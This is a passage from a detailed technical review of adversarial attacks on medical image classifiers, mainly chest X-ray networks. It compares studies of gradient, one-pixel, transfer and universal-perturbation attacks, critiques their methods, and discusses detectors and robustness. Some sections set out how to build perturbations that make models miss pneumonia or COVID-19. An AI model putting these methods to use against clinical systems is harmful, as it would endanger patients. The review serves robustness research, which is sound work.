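The near-zero accuracy under gradient attacks means something different from Finlayson's similar result, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used Foolbox, a software library designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). Its version of FGSM, for example, looks for the smallest step that works instead of using a fixed ε. Such a search will usually succeed at some size, so the useful measurement is how large the change had to be. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't report the sizes, so their attacks cannot be placed on the grey-level scale. The networks also misclassified 27% to 30% of the images before any attack.

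Foolbox's method may also explain why the gradient attacks transferred poorly. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the image barely past the first network's threshold, and such an image can easily fall on the correct side of another network's threshold. After successful attacks on diseased images, the networks' confidence in the wrong answer was only about 0.50 to 0.55, whereas Finlayson's PGD used its whole budget and reached 100%. If the first network already misclassified a clean image, no change was needed, so the second network would have received that image unaltered.

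The studies also used different kinds of surrogate. Finlayson and colleagues transferred attacks between two copies of the same architecture, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues transferred them between two different architectures. Comparing 15.1% with 43% to 59% therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the perturbation's size.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that blur left accuracy at 3% to 6%, which contradicts their statement that the attacks without gradients were almost unsuccessful. A better objection to these attacks is that people can see them. The team could easily spot most of the images altered by blur, contrast reduction, noise or local search, although the paper reports no test with radiologists. Blur still matters for reliability because a patient's movement can also blur an X-ray.

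In one transfer test, contrast reduction computed on NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 0.70 to 0.81, possibly because the attack uses the true label to set how much it changes each image. The remaining contrast may therefore contain information about the label that the second network can use.

Average pooling raised NASNet-Large's accuracy under local search from 0.32 to 0.72, the same as on clean images. But for Inception-ResNet-v2, it barely changed accuracy under local search, and accuracy under noise fell from 0.32 to 0.14. Neither kind of pooling helped against white-box gradient attacks.

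### Can one pixel change the diagnosis?

The single-pixel attack failed on all 200 images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues concluded that it works on colour photographs but not on X-rays, because changing one grey pixel is too little to fool a deep network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) reported success rates of 85% to 95% for one-pixel attacks on the same dataset, ChestX-ray14.

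There were good reasons to expect the one-pixel attack to fail. In the linear example from the first section, turning one average pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.002, about a thousandth of the shift from changing every pixel slightly. For one pixel to matter, the image must already be very close to the threshold, or the network must respond to that pixel far more strongly than a linear model would. The attack also gets harder as images get larger. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed the answer for 68% of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, but for only 16% of the larger ImageNet photographs.

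The two X-ray studies searched for the pixel in different ways. According to Rauber and colleagues, Foolbox's single-pixel attack only tries turning a pixel white or black. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the attack checks a chosen number of pixels, such as 1,000. NASNet-Large normally takes images 331 pixels wide, so 1,000 pixels would be less than 1% of the total.

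Tsai and colleagues applied differential evolution, the method of Su and colleagues, to images 224 pixels wide. The method starts with 100 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a grey level. It makes each new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. It compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps whichever brings the model closer to a wrong answer. The search can run for 100 rounds, or about 10,000 attempts.

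The better search cannot be the whole explanation, because it did much worse on two other sets of chest X-rays. Tsai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 in each case.

| One-pixel test | Possible labels | Healthy image called diseased | Diseased image called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | Disease or no disease | 0% | 0% |
| Tsai and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | Any combination of 14 findings | 95% | 39% |
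| Tsai and colleagues, pneumonia dataset | Pneumonia or normal | 64% | 0% |
| Tsai and colleagues, COVID-19 dataset | COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | 21% | 1.5% for COVID-19, 4% for pneumonia |

On ChestX-ray14, Tsai and colleagues counted any change in the list of findings as a successful attack. With 14 findings, the attacker needed to cross only one of 14 thresholds. Of the 357 successful attacks on diseased images, 120 left the original finding in place and only added another. Another 156 removed every finding, which is 39% of the 400 attempts.

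The training probably also made this model easier to attack. They left out all the normal images, because otherwise the model could have scored well by predicting "normal" every time. As a result, it had no training examples in which all 14 findings should get a low score. In the tests, attacks on normal images had the highest success rate.

The pneumonia model also tended to predict disease. Before any attack, it detected every pneumonia case but misclassified 35% of the normal images. Many of the normal images it got right may have been close to the threshold, which would explain why altering one pixel changed the classification of 64% of the normal images but none of the pneumonia images. Altering three pixels still changed no pneumonia image to normal. Results were similar for a second network, DenseNet-121, on the COVID-19 dataset. The attack changed the classification of 18% of normal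 images to diseased, but only 1% of COVID-19 images and 4% of pneumonia images to normal.

Colour explains little of this variation. Across all their medical datasets, Tsai and colleagues report average success rates of 25% for colour images and 19% for greyscale ones, but the rates for greyscale X-rays alone range from 0% to 95%. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes a smaller effect in work by Paul and colleagues on images from a lung cancer screening trial, where a one-pixel attack lowered accuracy by only 2% to 3%, compared with 36% for FGSM.

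A chest physician interviewed by Tsai and colleagues said that only changes from diseased to normal would worry doctors, because a false finding would usually lead to more tests and a correction. By that standard, one-pixel attacks on the two- and three-class X-ray models almost always failed. The exception is the 39% success rate on ChestX-ray14, which comes from a model with an unusual training set but still shows that a single grey pixel can fool a network. Neither paper reports how close the clean images were to the threshold, which would best show why the results differ.

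### How later reviews compare

The two 2018 experiments used different networks, tasks and software, but in both, white-box gradient attacks reduced accuracy to about zero. Later reviews support this result. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that comparisons of chest X-ray models consistently find them vulnerable, although research on X-rays is still fairly limited. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) reach the same conclusion for radiology in general and warn that radiologists may be unable to see the changes. *Adversarial attacks in radiology*, a systematic review by Sorin, Soffer and colleagues, covers mammography, CT and MRI as well as chest X-rays, whereas the 2018 experiments used a single X-ray dataset.

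The reviews also agree with Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues that gradient attacks work best. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey of medical imaging which found that these attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, are the most effective and therefore the most widely used.

There is less reason to treat the exact numbers from 2018 as typical. Both teams used ChestX-ray14, with its text-mined labels, and asked a yes-or-no question, so their results cannot show whether an attacker could remove one finding from a multi-label report and leave the rest unchanged. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, tested seven models on three datasets and 18 diseases. How robust a model appeared depended heavily on the dataset, the architecture and the measure of robustness. They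 argue that earlier studies paid too little attention to diseases that occur together and to disagreement among the experts who label the images.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent systematic review of single-pixel attacks. Its 32 studies fit the explanation above, since success falls as images get larger and one medical study found greyscale images harder to attack than colour ones. Morshed and colleagues warn against comparing success rates between papers, because the datasets, models and goals differ too much. Only four of the studies used highly diverse data, and almost none tested vision transformers, a newer type of network. On chest X-rays, the same method succeeded on 95% of normal images in one test and on no pneumonia images in another, which does not support the review's opening claim that one pixel can "reliably"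 cause confident errors in fields including medical diagnosis.

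## The claim that medical models break more easily

The 2018 experiments showed that attacks can fool medical classifiers, but not whether these models fail more easily than classifiers of everyday photographs. In a 2019 preprint, later published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2021, Ma and colleagues argued that medical models do fail more easily.

The team retrained ResNet-50 networks for the same three two-class tasks as Finlayson and colleagues, on retinal photographs, skin photographs and chest X-rays (pneumothorax or no finding). They also trained a three-class X-ray model, with masses as the third class, and a four-class model, with nodules as the fourth. They then ran white-box attacks with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. One of the attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), is essentially PGD without the random starting point.

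The table gives the accuracy of the chest X-ray models at ε = 0.3/255.

| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Carlini and Wagner, PGD version | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

8-bit rounding could erase a perturbation limited to 0.15 or 0.3 of a grey level. With a limit of one grey level (1.0/255), the three multi-step attacks cut accuracy to zero on all the chest X-ray models and to below 0.5% on the retinal and skin models.

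Accuracy under attack mostly fell as the number of classes rose. The attacks were untargeted, and a four-class model can give three wrong answers, compared with one for a two-class model.

### An uneven comparison with photographs

Ma and colleagues say that attacks on natural images, by contrast, often need a budget above 8/255. They cite a graph from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

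The figure of 8/255 refers to targeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues pushed each photograph towards the class the network considered least likely, because an untargeted attack might only change one breed of sled dog into another. Forcing the least likely class is harder than causing any mistake at all, which is all Ma's attacks had to do.

The graph also can't show what happens below one grey level, because its smallest budget is 2 grey levels. At that budget, a single-step attack already halved the network's accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also report that their targeted attack made the network misclassify most images even at relatively small budgets.

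*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) allows a closer comparison. It reports untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 17.8% at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1, and to zero at 4/255. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) also reports 0% accuracy for an undefended ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255.

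Models trained on everyday photographs also fail at budgets far below 8/255. Ma's X-ray model still looks more fragile, although it had a serious weakness even before it was attacked. Only about 0.6% of its correct answers stayed correct under PGD at 0.3/255, compared with 23% for the ImageNet model at a similar budget.

### High accuracy from a poor model

On clean images, Ma's two-class chest X-ray model had an accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC of only 61.25%. The likely reason is class imbalance. When few images show disease, a model can miss most of those and still be right nearly all the time.

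Ma and colleagues don't report how many images were in each class. They used 61,602 images, and ChestX-ray14 contains only about 5,300 with pneumothorax, so at least 91% must have had no finding.

The published percentages also suggest that the team calculated the AUC from the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores. An AUC calculated this way is the average of the share of diseased images that the model detects and the share of healthy images that it correctly labels as healthy. For the skin model, the published accuracy is 87.62% and the published AUC is 78.74%. This method gives exactly those figures if 135 of the 533 test images were malignant and the model correctly classified 82 of those and 385 of the 398 benign images.

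Suppose 250 of the 8,383 test X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the model detected 66 of them and cleared 7,813 of the 8,133 healthy ones. Its accuracy would be 94% and its AUC 61%, close to the published values. But it would miss almost three-quarters of the pneumothoraces, and a program that always answered "no finding" would be more accurate, at 97%.

The fall to 0.56% mostly reflects false alarms, because nearly all the images that the model had classified correctly were healthy. The figure gives almost no information about whether such a small change could hide a pneumothorax. At a budget of 1.0/255, the AUC fell to zero too, so those attacks also reversed the few correct detections.

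A model that has barely learned to recognise a disease also poorly represents one that a hospital might use. Better evidence comes from *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the 2022 study that set a different budget for each type of image. Its ResNet-50 separated pneumonia from normal X-rays with 96.9% accuracy on clean images. The study attacked about 150 images from each class, and PGD at ε = 1, presumably one grey level, reduced the model's accuracy to 0.83%. A competent chest X-ray model can therefore fail at about one grey level, but the more striking result at 0.3/255 comes from models trained on Ma's unbalanced data.

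### Are the images or the networks to blame?

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical models might be more fragile. The first is that rich biological texture may draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the loss, highlighted much larger areas in some medical images than in photographs.

They call this only a partial answer, because photographs can have complex textures too. Another problem is that a saliency map displays the same gradient that FGSM uses. A large marked area therefore confirms that the model is sensitive to changes in many places, but it doesn't establish that texture is the cause.

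Their main explanation is that networks designed to recognize 1,000 kinds of object are too large for simple medical tasks. Medical images produced much simpler patterns inside the network than photographs did. They argue that a network with far more capacity than it needs could fit the training data with a function that changes sharply around each image.

To look for such sharp changes, they plotted the loss around individual images, using

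x′ = x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

Here g is the direction that raises the loss fastest according to the target model's own gradient, and g⊥ is a direction taken from separately trained surrogate models. The team increased ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss for each pair of values as a surface. The surface rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

A steep loss surface fits the claim that medical models are fragile, but it doesn't show how much an image must change before the model gets it wrong. Doubling all of a model's raw scores would leave its yes-or-no answers unchanged but roughly double the loss on a confidently wrong answer, so some of the steepness could come from overconfidence. The plots also can't show that network size is responsible, because Ma and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 design throughout.

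The 2022 study did vary the network, comparing a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, all trained from random starting weights. Each was trained ten times on different splits of the data, and all five scored between 96% and 98% on clean chest X-rays. The table shows their accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retinal scan, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
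| Five layers | 88.37% | 92.63% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.07% | 53.30% | 55.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.10% | 38.17% | 35.23% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.43% | 41.83% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83% | 43.63% | 36.13% |

The paper recommends that medical users who lack the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs well enough. The gap on chest X-rays is large, but for each type of image, the table uses the perturbation budget at which the networks differed most.

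The results are less clear about the effect of size itself. Most of the gap is between the five-layer network and the ResNets, and beyond 20 layers, extra depth made little difference on the skin and retinal images. The five-layer network also has a different design, with large 7 by 7 filters. It starts with 32 filters and doubles the number at each layer, which gives it about 8.5 million weights, probably more than the ResNet-8 has. If so, the more robust network had fewer layers but more weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too many weights make a network vulnerable.

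Studies of models trained on photographs also give mixed results on whether larger models or more pretraining images improve robustness. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, attacked ImageNet models with a budget of one grey level and found that larger models tended to be more robust. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found a case where the smaller of two transformers was more robust. They also found that pretraining on more images did not significantly help, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it did.

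### Scans and photographs under the same attack

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) compared medical and non-medical images within a single experiment. They trained VGG16 networks to recognise cancer in mammograms, brain MRI and CT scans of lung nodules. They also trained the same type of network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

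At ε = 0.002, PGD reduced accuracy from 75% to 27% on CT, from 76% to 28% on mammograms and from 94% to 24% on MRI. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on MNIST. Joel and colleagues concluded that medical models are substantially more vulnerable.

However, the medical images were also much larger. The CT and MRI inputs were 224 pixels wide and the mammograms 116, while the digits and photographs were 32. An image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels as one 32 pixels wide. In the linear example from the first section, an attacker who can change more pixels can shift the score further. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of image size from that of medical content.

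Comparing the same scans with the full-size ImageNet photographs gives a different result. The next table shows results for perturbations of about a quarter of a grey level, assuming that pixels run from 0 to 1 in both Joel's study and the ImageNet study.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, chest X-ray (0.15 or 0.3 grey levels) | 93.99% | 0.56% | About 0.6% |
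| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 17.8% | 23% |
| Joel, CT | 75.41% | 41.84% | 23% to 55% |
| Joel, mammogram | 76.43% | 45.36% | 29% to 59% |
| Joel, MRI | 93.64% | 61.36% | 59% to 66% |
| Joel, CIFAR-10 | 86.13% | 85.29% | At most 99% |

The ranges for the scans allow for the possibility that Joel's attacks corrected some of the model's original mistakes. At larger budgets, accuracy on MRI levelled off at 6.36%, exactly the share of images the model had misclassified before the attack. The attack seems to have flipped every answer, including the wrong ones.

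Even at the low end of these ranges, the ImageNet model was about as fragile as the CT model and more fragile than the other two. Joel's results therefore can't support a general claim that medical models break more easily than natural-image models. The comparison also doesn't prove that photographs are easier to attack, because the networks differed and AutoAttack is stronger than Joel's ten-step PGD.

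*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) provides the fairest comparison. It used seven radiology datasets, including CheXpert, and four datasets of natural images, and turned every task into a choice between two equally common classes. Konz and Mazurowski trained the same six networks on each task, using images 224 pixels wide and the same range of training set sizes. This removes the differences in image size, class balance and number of classes that complicate the earlier studies.

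FGSM attacks with perturbations of 1 to 8 grey levels typically raised the loss more for the medical models, which supports the direction of Ma's claim.

Konz and Mazurowski link the difference to what they call label sharpness, a measure of how alike two images can be while having different labels:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

K is the maximum over pairs from 1,000 sampled images, and the labels y are 0 or 1. Pairs with the same label give 0, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. The typical value was about 2.5 times higher for medical datasets. A scan with a small tumour may look nearly the same as a healthy one, whereas images of a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. A model that labels both scans correctly has to change its answer over a short distance, so a smaller perturbation can be enough to cause an error.

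This explanation is more convincing than texture, and it resembles the nodule example in the second section, where an attacker needed to cover only half the difference between a healthy and a diseased image. Still, the evidence is a correlation across eleven datasets. Depending on the network, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for perturbations of one grey level and from 0.18 to 0.58 for perturbations of eight. Any other consistent difference between radiology and natural images could produce a similar pattern, and the paper acknowledges that other factors may matter. FGSM is also a weak attack, and a rise in loss does not show how many predictions became wrong.

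More recent papers repeat the claim, relying on the earlier experiments. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) repeats Ma's finding and both explanations as background. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes medical systems as substantially less stable than models of natural images and gives accuracy figures that match Joel's. Konz and Mazurowski's controlled comparison supports the claim better than Ma's or Joel's study does, but it shows a tendency across datasets, not a fixed ratio such as eightfold.

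### Can software spot an attacked image?

Ma and colleagues' second finding seems somewhat reassuring. They trained simple detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones, and the best kind had an AUC above 98% for every attack on all three types of medical image. They report that leading detectors for natural images often score below 80% against some attacks.

The detectors used deep features, the numbers that the classifier calculates on the way to its answer, rather than the pixels themselves. In Ma's networks, the layer before the output reduces each image to 128 such numbers. One detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learned from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers indicate an attack. A second detector used a coarser, rounded version of the features.

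The kernel density detector measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the class the model predicts. An attacked X-ray that the model classifies as pneumothorax may have features far from those of any real pneumothorax, which gives it a low density.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, calculated at every layer of the network:

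LID = −1 / average of log(rᵢ / rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and rₙ the distance to the farthest one considered. With neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the result is about 1.4. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19, because all three are almost equally far away. The detector learns which values are typical of attacked images.

The table gives each detector's AUC on chest X-rays.

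| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner, PGD version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on deep features | 99.97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel density | 99.29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounded deep features | 87.63% | 96.35% | 92.07% | 99.16% |
| LID | 78.40% | 96.92% | 95.20% | 96.74% |

A detector trained only on FGSM or only on PGD recognised the other attacks perfectly. Ma and colleagues explain this with maps of the regions that influence the network's output. In photographs, an attack moved these regions to another part of the same object, for example from a cat's ear to its face. In medical images, it moved them from the lesion to unrelated areas, and the resulting features stood out because the normal ones were simple.

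For the chest X-rays, class imbalance could instead explain why attacks were easy to detect. The team attacked only images that the classifier had got right, and nearly all of those were healthy. After a successful attack, the classifier would therefore label nearly all the attacked images "pneumothorax" and nearly all the clean ones "no finding". In the example with 250 pneumothorax images, a rule that flagged every "pneumothorax" answer as an attack would have an AUC of about 99%. In a hospital, the same rule would flag every real pneumothorax that the model detected as an attack.

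The skin images are a better test because the same rule would reach only about 82% on them. The random forest scored at least 98.65%, so it must have detected some other trace of the attacks.

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on CT, mammography and MRI with balanced classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For PGD at ε = 0.004, a ResNet applied to the whole image was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI. A random forest on deep features was 91% accurate on CT, 67% on mammograms and 87% on MRI. Its features came from a separate network instead of the classifier under attack, which may be one reason it did worse than Ma's.

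Detection became less reliable as the perturbations got smaller. Joel, Avesta and colleagues point out that smaller perturbations also do less damage to the classifier, so the attacks that escape detection tend to be the weaker ones. These tests all used attacks designed to fool only the classifier, and attacks also designed to evade a detector are much harder to catch.

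## Attacks without access to the target model

The most damaging attacks in the earlier experiments used the target model's own gradients, which an outsider would not normally have. An outsider can develop the attack on a surrogate model instead. This worked almost perfectly for Finlayson and colleagues, whose transfer attack cut the AUC to 0.014, but their surrogate had the same design, pre-training and training data as the target.

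Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each of these similarities helps the attacker. They split the ChestX-ray14 development images by patient into two halves of about 43,000 images each and kept another 25,596 images for testing. They trained two designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on the two halves. Some networks started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs and others from random weights. The attacker wanted any wrong answer and could not send the target any test images beforehand.

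The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks of 2.55 grey levels and over both designs. In every case, the surrogate and target were trained on the same half of the data.

| Target | Surrogate | No attack | Attack, same design | Attack, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pre-trained | Random start | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
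| Random start | Pre-trained | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

When the surrogate and target were both pre-trained and had the same design, the attack reversed much of the target's ranking. A surrogate with a different design still reduced a pre-trained target to guessing. Without pre-training, a surrogate with a different design left the target with more than half of its advantage over guessing.

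Bortsova and colleagues explain this through decision boundaries, where a model's answer changes. They cite earlier evidence that the boundaries of different networks lie closer to each other than to typical images, so a perturbation that pushes an image across one network's boundary often pushes it across another's. Pre-training may bring the boundaries even closer, because two pre-trained networks of the same design start from identical weights, and networks of different designs may both retain features learned from the same photographs.

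Similarity between surrogate and target doesn't explain every result in the table. When their architectures differed, a randomly initialized surrogate lowered the AUC of pre-trained X-ray models by 0.19 but that of randomly initialized ones by only 0.11, even though the latter were more similar to the surrogate. Pre-trained X-ray models may therefore also be inherently more fragile. Retinal models showed the opposite pattern, with AUC falling by 0.08 for pre-trained targets and 0.31 for randomly initialized ones.

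How much pre-training helped the attacker also depended on the type of image. On retinal photographs, where pre-training raised the clean AUC from 0.86 to 0.94, attacks between pre-trained networks of the same design reduced the AUC to 0.00. Pre-training brought no improvement on lymph node tissue, and attacks there transferred better between randomly initialized networks. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer more easily when the models gain more from pre-training, but three types of image are too few to establish this.

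### When the attacker has different training data

A company may train its model on private X-rays that an attacker cannot obtain. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues trained surrogate models on the half of the patients not used to train the target, and then on about half of those patients. All the networks in this test started from random weights, and the target's AUC on clean images was 0.75.

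| Surrogate's training data | Attack, same design | Attack, different design |
|---|---|---|
| Same images as the target | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Other patients, 42,867 images | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Other patients, 23,666 images | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Training the attacker's model on different patients from the target's weakened the attack noticeably when the two models had the same design, but made almost no difference when their designs differed. However, the two patient groups were halves of the same dataset, labelled by the same method. A company's X-rays would probably differ more from public ones in equipment, patients and labels, which could weaken the attack further.

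The team also attacked targets trained on only 3,989 images, using surrogates trained on the full other half of the data. With a pre-trained surrogate, the AUC of a pre-trained target fell from 0.69 to 0.58 if the two had the same design and to 0.62 if their designs differed. When both were randomly initialized, the target's AUC fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. A developer would gain little from this apparent robustness, because the target performed no better on clean images than one trained on a full half of the data did when attacked using a surrogate of a different design.

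These experiments did not test attacks on a pre-trained target with plenty of private training data, which may be the most realistic case. When the surrogates were trained on other patients, the targets were either full-sized models trained from random initialization or very small models.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider avoiding pre-trained networks, popular designs and public training data, and keep design details secret. They present these measures as an addition to explicit defences, because they may reduce performance. On chest X-rays, giving up pre-training lowered the clean AUC by 0.03 with the larger training set and by 0.05 with the smaller one. This loss of performance would affect every patient, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

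Ma and colleagues concluded from white-box tests that medical models are easy to attack. The transfer results also weaken that conclusion, because in Bortsova's black-box tests the perturbations became visible before the attacks became highly effective.

### Is it the pattern or just the noise?

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the positions of the attacks' pixel changes, which left the L∞ and L2 norms exactly the same. The table compares the effects of the attacks and the shuffled perturbations on the average AUC, for targets and surrogates with random starts.

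| Budget (grey levels) | FGSM | FGSM, shuffled | PGD | PGD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | – |
| 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 7.7 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

Even at 7.7 grey levels, FGSM lowered the AUC by 0.23, while its shuffled version lowered it by 0.03, so the amount of noise explains only a small part of the drop. The attack depends on which pixels it brightens and which it darkens.

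Shuffling also removes any smoothness in the perturbation. If the attack had changed neighbouring pixels together, in streaks or blotches, shuffling would have turned those patterns into fine grain, which a network may tolerate better. A stricter control would apply one patient's perturbation, unshuffled, to another patient's X-ray. Even that might cause errors, because some perturbations can fool a model on many images.

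### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images. The attacker calculates it once and can then add it to every X-ray that passes through a compromised computer. It covers the whole image faintly, unlike the adversarial patch from 2018.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns from a set of training images. The program starts with a blank pattern ρ and adds it to a randomly chosen image x. If the model's answer doesn't change, the program takes a small FGSM step from the altered image:

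ρ′ = Π( ρ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + ρ), c)) )

c is the model's answer for the clean image, η is the step size, and Π shrinks the pattern if it exceeds the size limit. The program keeps the new pattern if it changes the answer for that image, then moves on to the next image. For a targeted attack, it steps towards the chosen answer instead.

The team gave the size limit as a percentage, ζ:

ζ = 100% × (norm of the pattern) / (average norm of an image in the dataset)

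The L∞ norm of an image is the value of its brightest pixel, which averaged 253 in the study's chest X-rays. A pattern with ζ = 4% could therefore change any pixel by up to 0.04 × 253, or about 10 grey levels. This is more than the largest limit that Bortsova and colleagues tested.

For the L2 norm, the same percentage is relative to the images' average L2 norm, which was 40,738. If this norm counts each pixel of the 299 by 299 images once, the root-mean-square brightness is 40,738 / 299, or about 136 grey levels. A pattern with ζ = 4% then has a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 grey levels, and individual pixels can change by more.

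Hirano and colleagues attacked seven pre-trained models that distinguished pneumonia X-rays from normal ones with an average accuracy of 98.4%. With the 10-level limit, the fooling rate, or the share of images whose classification changed, was 79.8% for Inception-v3 and ranged from 49% to 77% for the other models. A random pattern of the same size had a fooling rate of 3.0% on Inception-v3.

A single pattern with an L2 limit of 4% made Inception-v3 classify 80% of the normal images as pneumonia and 84% of the pneumonia images as normal. The linear explanation of adversarial examples can't account for this. In a linear model, a fixed pattern shifts the score of every image by the same amount, so it can push images towards "pneumonia" or towards "normal", but not both. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about half the answers would change, which is what happened with two older designs,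 VGG16 and VGG19.

Targeted patterns needed smaller changes to the image. With an L2 limit of 2%, or about 2.7 grey levels, one pattern made Inception-v3 label 96.1% of all test images "normal". The model missed 92% of the pneumonia cases, which is a more informative figure because half of the test images were normal to begin with.

The paper calls these patterns almost imperceptible but reports no viewing test with radiologists. A universal pattern may have a different texture from the FGSM and PGD changes in Bortsova's viewing test, so it could be easier or harder to see at the same perturbation size.

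### One pattern against COVID-19 models

In an earlier study by the same group, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They used the public weights, so they had white-box access. The brightest pixel in each image averaged 237 across the dataset, so a 1% perturbation equals 2.4 grey levels and a 2% perturbation equals 4.7.

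| Attack with an L∞ limit | Grey levels | Small model | Random pattern, small model | Large model | Random pattern, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 2.4 | 64.9% | 1.3% | 77.1% | 3.5% |
| Any wrong answer | 4.7 | 87.4% | 13.4% | 85.7% | 19.9% |
| Target: "normal" | 2.4 | 64.9% | 45.9% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| Target: "normal" | 4.7 | 96.1% | 39.4% | 93.9% | 35.9% |

The fooling rate in the first two rows seems to be the share of images for which the model's answer changed, as in the 2021 study, although the paper defines it as the share that the model gets wrong. The small model misclassified 7.4% of the clean images, so an error rate of 1.3% with a random pattern would mean that the noise had corrected most of its mistakes.

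The untargeted patterns mostly caused false positives. At 4.7 grey levels, both models classified almost every X-ray as COVID-19. Of the 231 test images, 200 showed no COVID-19, so misclassifying those alone gives a success rate of about 87%.

Hiding the disease took a larger change. At 2.4 grey levels, the small model still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images when the pattern pushed it towards "normal", but at 4.7 it missed almost all of them. The test set contained only 31 COVID-19 images and the training set only 152, so the size needed might differ for a model trained on more cases.

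### Patterns made from ordinary photographs

Keeping medical images private does not prevent these attacks. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, calculated universal patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs, which they converted to greyscale for the X-ray models. They reasoned that a network pre-trained on photographs changes little when retrained on medical images, so it may still respond similarly to both.

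At an L2 limit of 4%, the untargeted patterns changed about half of the pneumonia models' answers, mostly by making the models classify every X-ray as normal. The paper's explanation is that the models had classified about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia, so the program could change the most answers by finding a pattern that pushed images towards "normal".

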